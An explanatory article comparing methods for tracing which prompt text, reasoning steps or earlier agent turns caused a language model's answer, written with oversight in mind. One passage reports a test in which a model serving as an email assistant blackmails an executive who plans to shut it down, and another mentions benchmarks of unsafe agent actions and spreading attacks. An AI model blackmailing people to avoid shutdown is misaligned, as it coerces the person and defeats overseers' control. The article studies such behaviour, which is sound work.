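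The score is the area under the curve, roughly the average likelihood over the steps. Suppose the likelihood falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of its original value under one ranking, and to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 under another. The averages are 0.23 and 0.53, and the lower is better. This measure, called RISE, depends only on the order of the tokens. A variant called MAS adds a penalty when a token's share of the credit does not match the change in likelihood it causes.

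### What the next hop gains

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on RULER, a benchmark that scatters facts through distracting text, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. When the model had to follow chains of variables, FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, while no other method exceeded about 25%. On simple retrieval, its lead mostly shrank or disappeared. When the prompt asked for two facts, FlashTrace found 48% of the relevant tokens and IFR found 47%. When it asked for eight, FlashTrace found 7.5%, fewer than a random ranking would.

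On MATH, a set of competition problems, FlashTrace had a deletion RISE of 0.348, compared with 0.354 for IFR. The gap in MAS was wider, with 0.446 for FlashTrace and 0.490 for IFR. On MoreHopQA, whose questions take at least three steps of reasoning, FlashTrace scored 0.128 on RISE and 0.205 on MAS, and IFR scored 0.146 and 0.228.

These comparisons don't isolate the value of tracing further back, because FlashTrace also differs from the other methods in that it treats the answer as one span. Pan and colleagues varied the number of passes only on MoreHopQA. Lower scores are better.

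| Recursive passes | Hops in total | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The first recursive pass improved MAS by 0.004 and did not improve RISE, so it made the sizes of the scores slightly more accurate but not their order. Two more passes cancelled that gain. These results do not support the claim in Pan and colleagues' conference abstract that a single recursive hop substantially improves faithfulness. FlashTrace beat IFR by 0.019 on both measures even without recursion, so most of its advantage on this dataset must come from something else.

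Pan and colleagues suggest that one recursive pass resolves the important dependencies and that later passes add noise. But they also ran an exhaustive trace, which follows every reasoning token separately instead of merging them into a span. It improved the RISE and MAS scores by 0.012 each, to 0.116 and 0.193, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. The reasoning therefore held more information about the causes than FlashTrace recovered, so the flat results in the table may partly reflect what merging loses, and not only how few hops the task needs.

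### Adding up many weak paths

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found much larger gains from long paths. They study models that read images as well as text, dividing each image into small patches that the model processes like tokens. Their method, VTRACE, has three stages:

1. Use one forward pass to score how much each token contributes directly to every later token. Before scoring, subtract the average contribution of all image patches from each patch, and do the same for the words of the prompt, so that only what is distinctive about a token counts.
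2. Divide all the scores by the largest one, which gives a matrix W, and add up the paths of every length.
3. Mask the image, the text, and then both, and measure how much less likely the response becomes. Rescale the image scores to match the image's share of this drop.

The sum in stage 2 is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

Without γ, this is the sum that attribution graphs use, and a single matrix inversion again gives the total. Each edge in a path multiplies the path's weight by γ, much as a forget gate below 1 shrinks an old input at every step. With γ = 0.5, a path of eight edges counts for less than 1% of a direct edge of the same strength. With γ = 0.9, a path needs 45 edges to be reduced that much, and with γ = 1 length makes no difference. A small γ therefore acts as a gradual cut-off, where long paths still count but matter only if they are strong or numerous.

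In one example, an officer's cap in a photograph is important evidence for the answer. Direct attribution ranks the patch showing the cap 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path through the reasoning raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd. The cap influenced several words of the reasoning, including "wearing" and "badge", and each passed a little credit back to it. A pruning threshold could have removed all of these weak paths.

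The same pattern appears in the totals. Direct edges give the image 0.7% of the answer's credit, paths of up to two edges give it 1.6%, paths of up to eight give it 6.2%, and all paths together give it 8.5%. To check whether the added credit was accurate, Yuan and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests separately on the image patches and the question words. Including longer paths improved the ranking in all four tests.

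On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE beat all seven other methods, including FlashTrace. When image and text tokens were ranked together, its insertion score was 7.1% higher than the best alternative's and its deletion score was 18.0% lower. Limiting VTRACE to direct edges lowered the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470 and raised the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. Setting γ to 1, which means no cut-off, worked best.

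Yuan and colleagues observe that VTRACE can also miss parts of an image that the written reasoning does not clearly reflect. This matters for oversight because adding up paths through the reasoning helps most with causes mentioned there, and an overseer may be looking for one that is missing from it.

### Following a flow to the answer

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, start from a different problem, which is that much of the influence in a long response runs into dead ends, such as a calculation that the model later abandons. Credit is lost at each dead end, so early premises get too little and the last few steps get too much.

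Their method, FlowTracer, builds a graph from the model's attention weights. For each token i it computes h(i), the total influence that reaches the answer from there, and then changes the weight of every edge:

W′(i→k) = W(i→k) · h(k) / h(i)

Suppose a premise sends 0.4 of its influence to a step with h = 1 and 0.6 to an abandoned calculation with h = 0. Then h for the premise is 0.4, and the new weights are 1 and 0. Each token now passes on exactly what it receives, so nothing is lost.

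FlowTracer then sends an equal amount of flow into every prompt token and measures how much passes through each token on the way to the answer. Because every prompt token starts with the same amount, FlowTracer is better at finding reasoning tokens that carry a lot of flow than at finding the part of the prompt that mattered. Many of these high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks and variable names. Dong and colleagues use them mainly in training, to decide which tokens should receive more of the reward or penalty. When Yuan and colleagues ranked image and text tokens together, FlowTracer did worse than FlashTrace on all six benchmarks.

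### Why a second hop is enough in one study and not in another

The type of evidence probably explains part of the difference. A question about documents often depends on a few names or dates, which the reasoning can repeat word for word. One strong path then leads from the answer to the repeated name or date, and from there to the prompt. A model cannot quote an image patch, so the patch has to influence the answer through words that describe what it shows, and there may be many such words.

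FlashTrace is also poorly suited to finding weak paths. Pan and colleagues report that it spreads credit thinly when the evidence consists of many small signals, which can push important tokens out of the top ranks. They add that opposing contributions could cancel when FlashTrace sums the vectors in a span, although they did not see this harm the results. Even if more hops don't improve FlashTrace's results, they might help a method that keeps the tokens separate.

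However, VTRACE's results may exaggerate the general value of long paths. Its direct edges alone get an insertion score of 0.470, which is lower than IFR's on all six benchmarks, although IFR also measures only direct contributions. Adding the sum over paths improved IFR too when Yuan and colleagues tried it, but γ worked best at about 0.5. The right cut-off therefore depends on how a method scores its edges as well as on the model. VTRACE divides the direct scores entering a token by the largest score rather than by their total, so they can add up to more than 1. Long paths can then outweigh direct edges because there are so many of them, so γ = 1 may suit VTRACE but not a graph whose edges are shares of a total.

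The choice of measure also affects the results. If the same few sentences rank first at every depth, a deletion test in steps of 5% cannot detect improvements further down the ranking. The MoreHopQA test also used only 100 examples, so a difference of 0.004 could be due to chance. By contrast, a joint ranking of image and text can improve a lot when long paths move whole groups of image patches above unimportant words. Running both methods on the same tasks at every depth would show how much of the disagreement comes from the evidence and how much from the methods.

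### What the likelihood of a finished response leaves out

In both studies, the deletion and insertion tests keep the original response fixed and measure how likely the model is to write it again, which is narrower than explaining why the model decided as it did. Deleting "14:10" from the train prompt lowers the likelihood mainly where the reasoning first states the time. Later words stay likely because the reasoning still contains the time. The test can show that the time in the reasoning came from the prompt, but not that a different time would have changed the answer.

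The decision is also a small part of the score. VTRACE's tests average over the whole response, so if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 5 of answer, the answer is only 0.5% of the tokens. A prompt word that affects the style of the reasoning can therefore score higher than one that determines the decision.

One alternative is to measure how often the decision changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for classification tasks and explains that the choice of measure can affect which method performs best. If masking a word lowers the probability of the chosen label from 0.99 to 0.60, the decision may stay the same, but a much smaller drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can reverse it.

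Masked prompts also look unlike ordinary text. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a test of this kind is acceptable only if training prepared the model for such altered inputs. Masking usually doesn't meet that condition. The model may become less confident because the prompt is strange, not because the masked fact is missing. The scores can therefore be misleading. In research on images, a plainly incorrect attribution method called Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on existing measures, according to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025).

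Dong and colleagues' test of FlowTracer comes closer to the decision itself, because the model rewrote its response after the intervention. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems. The final answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens, and 14.9% when they blocked the tokens with the least flow. But the tokens with the most flow include much of the punctuation that structures the text, and blocking it could disrupt the model's reasoning whatever the problem was about.

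## Should the reasoning be held fixed or generated again?

FlashTrace, VTRACE (Yuan and colleagues), and DeltaTrace (Liang and colleagues) all explain a response the model has already written. The alternative is to change the prompt and let the model write its reasoning again. An invented example shows how much the results can differ.

Someone adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, suggesting that the answer is B. The hint raises the chance that the model's reasoning supports B from 0.2 to 0.8. The model then answers B with probability 0.95 if its reasoning supported B and 0.05 if it did not, whether or not the hint is still there.

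Now take a response whose reasoning argues for B, and delete the hint but keep the reasoning. The probability of answering B stays at 0.95, so the hint seems to have no effect. If the model writes its reasoning again instead, the probability of B is

- without the hint: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23
- with the hint: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

The hint therefore raises it by 0.54. Holding the reasoning fixed blocked the only route by which the hint could act. In Pearl's terms, the hint's direct effect is zero and its indirect effect is 0.54.

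A test that scores the written reasoning as well as the answer can still detect the hint. If the hint makes each argument for B four times as likely, removing the hint lowers the log-probability of the written argument by log 4, or about 1.39. As in the train example, though, the score does not show whether the answer would have changed without the hint.

Regeneration takes many samples because responses also differ by chance. In the example, if the model answers the question twice without the hint, there is a 35% chance that exactly one response will choose B. A hundred responses with the hint and a hundred without would be more than enough to detect a difference of 0.54. Measuring a change of 0.05 near even odds with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 800 of each.

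Regenerated reasoning may also differ in unintended ways. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) found that a reasoning model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The hint apparently made the model less likely to check its work, and a total effect includes that change as well as any new arguments for the hinted answer.

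Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the direct and indirect effects of hints in real models. For the direct effect, they added a hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they left the hint out but inserted the reasoning the model had written with it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the reasoning carried a significant part of the effect in all three of the smaller models, even though it never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was an answer hidden in metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the right options. In one larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so a test with fixed reasoning would probably have overstated that hint's influence.

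### Generating again from each sentence

It is also possible to keep the reasoning up to some point and regenerate only the rest. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten competition problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, the method works as follows:

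1. Keep everything before the sentence, and let the model write that sentence and the rest again 100 times.
2. Keep the sentence as well, and let the model write the rest 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the responses in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Measure how much the final answers in the two sets differ.

The hint example shows why the third step matters. If the argument for B is treated as one sentence, that sentence raises the chance of answering B from 0.77 to 0.95 when the hint is in the prompt, a rise of 0.18. Without the hint, the rise is 0.72. The sentence has the same effect on the answer in both cases, but the rise is smaller with the hint because the model was already likely to write it. Comparing the sentence only with reasoning that does not argue for B gives an effect of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 in both cases.

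Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four, which gives 20. In sentence 13 it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and after that far more of its continuations reached the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer right after this sentence does not reveal its importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion. Across all 20 solutions, calculation looked most important when answers were forced. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern for planning and doubt in a second model, based on Llama.

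They also looked inside the model in two ways. First, they identified "receiver" heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences that involved planning, doubt or self-checking. Removing the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, lowered its accuracy from 64% to 28%. Removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. Removing only 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The receiver heads therefore matter somewhat more than other heads, but the model does not depend on a small set of them.

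Second, they kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. They intended this to isolate direct effects, but the measure includes some indirect influence, because the model's internal values at the sentences in between can still change and pass the effect on. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which is too weak for one method to substitute for the other.

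Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Even one set of 100 continuations per sentence requires more than 14,000 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each is as long as the text it replaces.

### What later resampling studies changed

Replacing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can bring the idea up again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They applied this to a test in which a model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. In some responses, the model blackmails him. By the original measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When resampling kept the ideas out, planning sentences mattered more, while sentences about the model's own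 survival, which a reader would probably have taken for the motive, had almost no effect.

They also found that edits have little effect if the model would not have written them itself. Handwritten sentences urging caution, and similar sentences copied from other responses, barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated at that point changed it much more. If an edit has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't affect the decision.

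In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticise how Bogdan and colleagues compare answers. Bogdan and colleagues' measure shows how much the distribution of answers shifted, but not whether it shifted towards the model's final answer, and shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the result. The measure also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same next sentence, because few different replacements remain. Du and colleagues instead measure how much a step changes the probability of the final answer, using 50 continuations per step.

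By this measure, few steps matter. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1 with long reasoning mode off, and the share was even lower with it on. Steps that dealt with uncertainty were again among the most influential in correct solutions. With long reasoning on, calculations were too, although Bogdan and colleagues had ranked them low. The two studies agree on uncertainty steps despite using different models, problems and measures, so the importance of those steps is better supported than that of planning.

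The wording of a step doesn't reliably show how important it is. In one solution, two steps both began with the possibility that the model had made a mistake. One left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to 94%. A small effect also doesn't mean that a step was unnecessary. Du and colleagues point out that a calculation can be essential to the answer and still score zero, because the model would have done it in any continuation.

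### Scoring the text that the model wrote

AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced in June 2026, avoids regeneration altogether. It divides the prompt into units x₁ … x_S, such as sentences, and the reasoning and answer into units y₁ … y_T. It then describes the average log-probability per token of each written unit y_t with a linear equation:

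log-probability of y_t = Σ α(s,t) · I(x_s) + Σ β(r,t) · I(y_r) + γ(t) + error

The first sum covers the units of the prompt, and the second covers the units the model wrote before y_t. I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, so α and β give the influence of each earlier unit. The program estimates them by removing one unit at a time and running the model over the remaining text. Each run shows the effect on every later unit, so S + T runs are enough for the whole response.

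When each run removes only one unit, each coefficient equals the drop in log-probability when that unit is missing, unless the fit includes a penalty for large coefficients. The data cannot be used to test whether the effects are additive, because no run removes two units together.

This is a serious limitation because reasoning often repeats itself. Removing one of two equivalent statements changes little, so both score near zero, as with the repeated blood-pressure readings. When two facts affect the decision only in combination, like the drug and the aspirin, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so their scores add up to twice that effect.

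Wei and colleagues also added an equal number of runs that each removed two random units, which improved the results by about 1% at most. This small gain is not evidence that joint effects between units are rare. A response with 150 units has 11,175 possible pairs, and 150 extra runs would test little more than 1% of them. A linear equation also has no term for the joint effect of two units.

The tests covered four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets: GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). In a deletion test, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier units and measured the effect on the log-probability of each written unit. AttriCoT did better than the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K,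 it led the stronger version of that method by 3% to 19%. Asking a language model to rank the units gave much worse results.

The test favours AttriCoT because it measures the same kind of drop that AttriCoT uses to rank the units, whereas the attention-blocking method measures changes to all possible next tokens. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling, so the result does not show that keeping the text fixed explains a decision better.

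The scores also varied with a step's position in the response. Steps in the middle of the reasoning had about the same average influence on later steps, while the first and last steps had sometimes more and sometimes less. In two of the models, influence fell towards the end on GSM8K but rose on MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. In another, it was lower at both ends. The prompt's relative influence was high at the start, declined, and then usually peaked again between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models return to the question to check their answers, but they have not tested this. Prompt text can affect late steps directly, so a trace that goes back only a few steps from the answer may still reach the prompt.

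### When the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, added a phrase that made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. They tested three models on mathematics, logic and science problems.

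In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This is better evidence of a sudden change than finding a boundary in each response, since every response has a largest rise. The boundary's position varied mainly with the model. Gemma 4 (26B) often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. By that measure, the rest of the reasoning came after the answer had settled. In much of this later text, the model expressed doubt or rechecked the result, but confidence never fell below the midpoint between its levels with no reasoning and with all of it.

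To check that the later text matters less, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is uneven, because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were wrong, but had no later reasoning to use when the earlier numbers were wrong. The answer also changed in 28% of runs when half the later numbers were wrong, so the model does not simply ignore that text.

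The study also excludes many responses. It drops those in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. It also drops responses in which a temporary answer and the final one begin with the same token, because the confidence measure cannot distinguish them. The shares therefore apply only to responses in which reasoning clearly helped, and do not measure how often a model needs to reason.

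The exclusions may also explain why studies disagree about how much task difficulty matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b could often give their final answer almost from the start on questions that mainly test recall. On graduate-level science questions, when the models were made to answer before they had finished reasoning, their accuracy started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the difficulty of the task, but they had already removed the responses in which the answer was easiest to reach.

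### Where a trace should begin

If the answer settled early in the reasoning, the final sentences may only restate it, and a trace limited to two hops can use both on restatements. When Macar and colleagues had a model screen job applications, sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of their own, because earlier reasoning had determined the outcome. Starting the trace at the sentence where the answer settled avoids this problem.

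Which sentence settles the answer depends on how one defines "settled". In the base-16 problem, the model could give 19 as a forced answer only after the calculation, but resampling showed it turning towards 19 at sentence 13. A check of the arithmetic should start from the calculation, while an explanation of why the model abandoned 20 should start from sentence 13. If the question is why the model failed to correct a mistake, the trace should include the later text, because a correction could have come there.

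If the model gives the same answer without any reasoning, the trace should start with the prompt's direct effect on the answer. This can also apply when the model does reason, if the prompt contains a strong hint. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B moral questions with and without a hint. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without the hint but only 15% with it, because the hint had usually made the answer nearly certain before the first step. Searching the hinted responses for a decisive sentence would miss the cause, which was in the prompt.

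### Which question each design answers

To find out whether a hint, a name or an instruction changed a decision, an overseer has to change the prompt and regenerate all the reasoning. Every other design keeps some of the original text, so it misses any effect the prompt has by changing that text. The other designs are better suited to explaining how one particular response was produced.

| Design | Question | Result in the hint example |
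|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt and keep the reasoning | Does the prompt still affect the answer once the reasoning exists? | The hint has no effect |
| Keep the text and score its likelihood | What made the model likely to write this text? | The hint makes the argument for B four times as likely |
| Keep the text before a sentence and regenerate from there | Did this sentence change the answer the model was heading for? | With the hint present, the argument raises the chance of B from 0.77 to 0.95 |
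| Cut the reasoning and force an answer | When could the model first give its final answer? | Usually once it has argued for B |
| Change the prompt and regenerate everything | Would a different prompt have led to a different answer? | The hint raises the chance of B from 0.23 to 0.77 |

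## How many steps back must a trace go in an agent's transcript?

Attribution can credit a model's written reasoning for influence that came from the prompt, and in a long conversation this can happen at every turn. An agent may look up a booking, tell the customer what it found, and later act on its own message without rereading the booking. A trace that stops at that message reaches a restatement of the booking details and misses the lookup they came from.

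In an agent's transcript, the nodes are usually whole turns. User messages and system instructions come from outside the model. The model writes the tool calls, often with values copied from earlier turns. Tool results come from outside but depend on the model's calls. The model's replies and summaries can repeat, combine or distort anything before them, and stored memories can bring in material from earlier conversations. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. The paper traces the refund to a stored memory that past refunds had earned high scores.

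Experiments confirm that a model's earlier turns can change later results. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 237 conversations in which models did worse when given a task in pieces than all at once. In each replay, they replaced one of the model's messages with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model regenerate its later replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the final result. The size of the effect was almost uncorrelated (−0.005) with the distance between the replaced message and the last user message, so a trace limited to the last few turns would miss many turns that matter. The study selected conversations that had gone badly, so it does not show how common these effects are in general.

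### How Tokengeist traces a claim

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, follow a claim back through a transcript as follows:

1. Take the claim as the target and score every sentence in the earlier turns for its influence on it. Each turn gets the score of its strongest sentence.
2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If a kept turn is a user message or a system instruction, end that branch.
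4. If it is a tool result, link it to the call that produced it, and continue from the call.
5. If the model wrote it, make its whole text the new target and return to step 1, using only the turns before it.
6. Stop after eight hops.

At each node, the program then drops every edge that scores less than 85% of the strongest edge's score. Any one-hop attribution method can supply the scores. The simplest method averages the model's attention weights over all layers and heads. With this method, the full trace takes three to four times as long as a single hop.

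In the main example, an airline's agent tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. One-hop attribution gives the highest score to turn 27, a tool result that confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The full trace reaches turn 24, where the agent worked out that the customer was eligible by combining the customer's health reason from turn 23 with an insurance field in a tool result at turn 9. The lookups behind that result trace back to the user ID the customer gave in turn 3.

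Someone checking the claim needs turns 9 and 23. Turn 3 only shows whose record the agent opened, which matters if it opened the wrong one. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) makes this choice explicit by letting the auditor's question determine which source to look for.

### What the extra hops find

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 targets in 685 conversations, each with a reference graph of the turns behind it. The conversations come from ConFETTI, a collection of dialogues with tool calls, and τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. With attention as the scorer, tracing back one hop found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset, and the full trace found 82% to 94%.

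This gain could be due to the fixed link from tool results to their calls, the repeated attribution of the model's own turns, or both. To separate their effects, Tang and colleagues also tested one-hop attribution with only the link added. The table gives averages over four models. Edge F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are correct with the share of reference edges found, and a perfect score is 1.

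| Dataset and measure | One hop | One hop plus tool-call link | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, edge F1 | 0.384 | 0.567 | 0.703 |
| ConFETTI, sources found | 33.7% | 52.0% | 91.9% |
| τ-bench, edge F1 | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.525 |
| τ-bench, sources found | 15.4% | 16.2% | 86.9% |

The link accounts for more than half of the gain in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on τ-bench. It contributes almost nothing to finding the sources on τ-bench, so nearly all of that improvement must come from recursion.

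The share of sources found is a poor measure when used alone, because finding a source is easier than finding the path to it, and a large graph can include many sources without distinguishing them from irrelevant turns. On τ-bench, the full trace reached 87% of the sources, but its edge F1 was 0.525. Tokengeist's graphs on this benchmark average about 18 turns, while the conversations average 27. Even a scorer that only compared the meaning of sentences, without reading the model's internal values, found 76.5% of the sources when applied recursively, with an edge F1 of 0.147.

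### How many hops were enough

Tang and colleagues tested different hop limits with one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on held-out conversations. On ConFETTI, where the longest path behind a target averages 3.6 hops, edge F1 rose steeply up to a limit of four and then levelled off. On τ-bench, where the average is 6.9, it levelled off at about eight. They tested no limits between four and eight, so the τ-bench figure is approximate.

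Much of this depth comes from the way the graphs represent tools. If the agent answers from a single lookup, the trace takes three hops, from the claim to the tool result, then to the call, and then to the user message that supplied the value. Each additional lookup that needs a value from the one before adds two hops, so a chain of n lookups takes 2n + 1 hops. The most common depths in the benchmark are three on ConFETTI and seven on τ-bench, the same depths that one lookup and three chained lookups would produce.

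A limit chosen from average performance may still cut off the longest chains, because losing the start of a few chains would barely change the average score. Tang and colleagues say that eight hops are enough to cover every reference path in full, but the longest paths have 12 hops on ConFETTI and 17 on τ-bench. An eight-hop trace will miss the beginning of such a path unless a shorter route leads to the same source.

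Distance in turns matters too. On ConFETTI, one-hop attribution found 65% of sources that were one hop back and within four turns. It found 30% of those two or three hops back and within four turns, and 32% of those one hop back but at least ten turns away. Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of hops matters much more than distance. That conclusion relies on the few sources that are at least four hops back within four turns, which are rare because every turn in between has to be a hop. The full trace found 87% to 96% of sources on ConFETTI at every combination of depth and distance.

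### Why more branches can make the trace worse

A trace can also be too wide. On the ConFETTI conversations set aside for testing, following only the strongest earlier turn at each step gave an edge F1 of 0.729. Keeping three turns at each step without pruning lowered it to 0.490, because most of the extra edges were wrong. With pruning, keeping two or three turns gave 0.736, barely better than keeping one.

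A single chain may still not be enough for some transcripts. On τ-bench, 73% of targets have more than one source, compared with only 30% on ConFETTI, and Tang and colleagues did not test the number of branches on τ-bench. Pruning can also remove a real cause. If the strongest earlier turn scores 0.10, a turn that scores 0.08 is dropped from the graph, even if it contains the instruction that an overseer is looking for.

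### What agreement with a reference graph can show

Four OpenAI models annotated the targets to produce candidate reference graphs. Tang and colleagues chose among these by majority vote and settled 52 difficult cases by hand, but wrote no graph from scratch. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 graphs from the first model and found 95 correct or with only minor problems. The three later models' graphs agreed closely, but the models shared a prompt and a developer, so they may have made the same mistakes.

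The annotation rules exclude some causes by design. The models must omit a turn that states only a general goal, such as wanting to update an address, if no later turn uses a value from it. Claims about company policy also count as untraceable, because the recorded conversation does not include the policy. A trace can therefore match the reference graph perfectly without explaining why the agent took on the task or applied a rule.

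The benchmark also cannot show whether ordinary conversation needs such deep traces, because almost all of its long paths run through tool calls. The models that computed the attributions were small, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on τ-bench they processed conversations written by GPT-4.1. Their attention shows how they processed the text, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 produced it. When Tang and colleagues had two of the small models write the agent's turns themselves, the full trace still did much better than one hop. But they could score only targets whose whole path the model had reproduced, and these tended to have shorter paths.

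Agreement with annotations is weaker evidence than an intervention. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the agent's state partway through a run, changing only the history it sees, and letting the run continue.

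Restoring a state exactly is difficult because a copy can omit something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states with a fixed script in place of a model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, continuations from supposedly exact copies differed from the original run in 9 states. At a failure rate of 20%, they differed in 20. The copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. An analyst should therefore check that an unchanged history reproduces the original run before testing a changed one.

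### Nearby and distant causes

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,351 agent runs that end in a task-aligned action, an unsafe action or a refusal. Each run has one main cause, and some runs that end in unsafe actions also have a chain of further steps. The paper treats a tool call and its result as one node, so three chained lookups take four hops instead of the seven they would take in Tokengeist.

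They compared two ways of scoring earlier turns. Incremental scoring, which they adopt from Qian and colleagues, reveals the transcript one turn at a time and credits each turn with the rise in the log-probability of the target:

log p(target | turns up to i) − log p(target | turns up to i−1)

Leave-one-out scoring removes one turn at a time and measures the drop, as AttriCoT does with sentences. The table shows how often each method ranked the main cause first.

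| Target | Position of main cause | Cases | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned action | Just before target | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Task-aligned action | Further back | 292 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | Just before target | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe action | Further back | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | Just before target | 205 | 18.0% | 94.6% |
| Refusal | Further back | 204 | 12.7% | 44.6% |

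Overall, leave-one-out found the main cause in 54% of runs and incremental scoring found it in 37%. Leave-one-out's lead comes entirely from causes just before the target, where the pooled rates are 92% and 45%. For causes further back, the rates are 30% and 32%. The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because those runs typically had only two candidates, the system instructions and the user's request.

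Restatements probably explain part of the pattern. Suppose a user gives an instruction and the agent later repeats it in a plan. The log-probability of the resulting action is −10 with neither turn, −4 with the instruction alone, −2.5 with the plan alone, and −2 with both. Incremental scoring gives the instruction 6 and the plan 2. Leave-one-out also gives the plan 2, but it gives the instruction only 0.5 because the plan still contains it. Leave-one-out did badly on task-aligned actions once other steps came between the action and the user's original request, which is usually the main cause.

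The results for chains partly fit this explanation. Leave-one-out was better than incremental scoring at finding the steps that carried out an unsafe action in all three groups of runs. Incremental scoring was better in two of the three at finding the earlier steps through which an attack had spread, though one of those two groups had only 12 such runs. Incremental scoring may also credit the opening turns merely for establishing the topic and language. Neither method follows causes recursively, so the benchmark does not yet show whether a longer trace would find distant causes.

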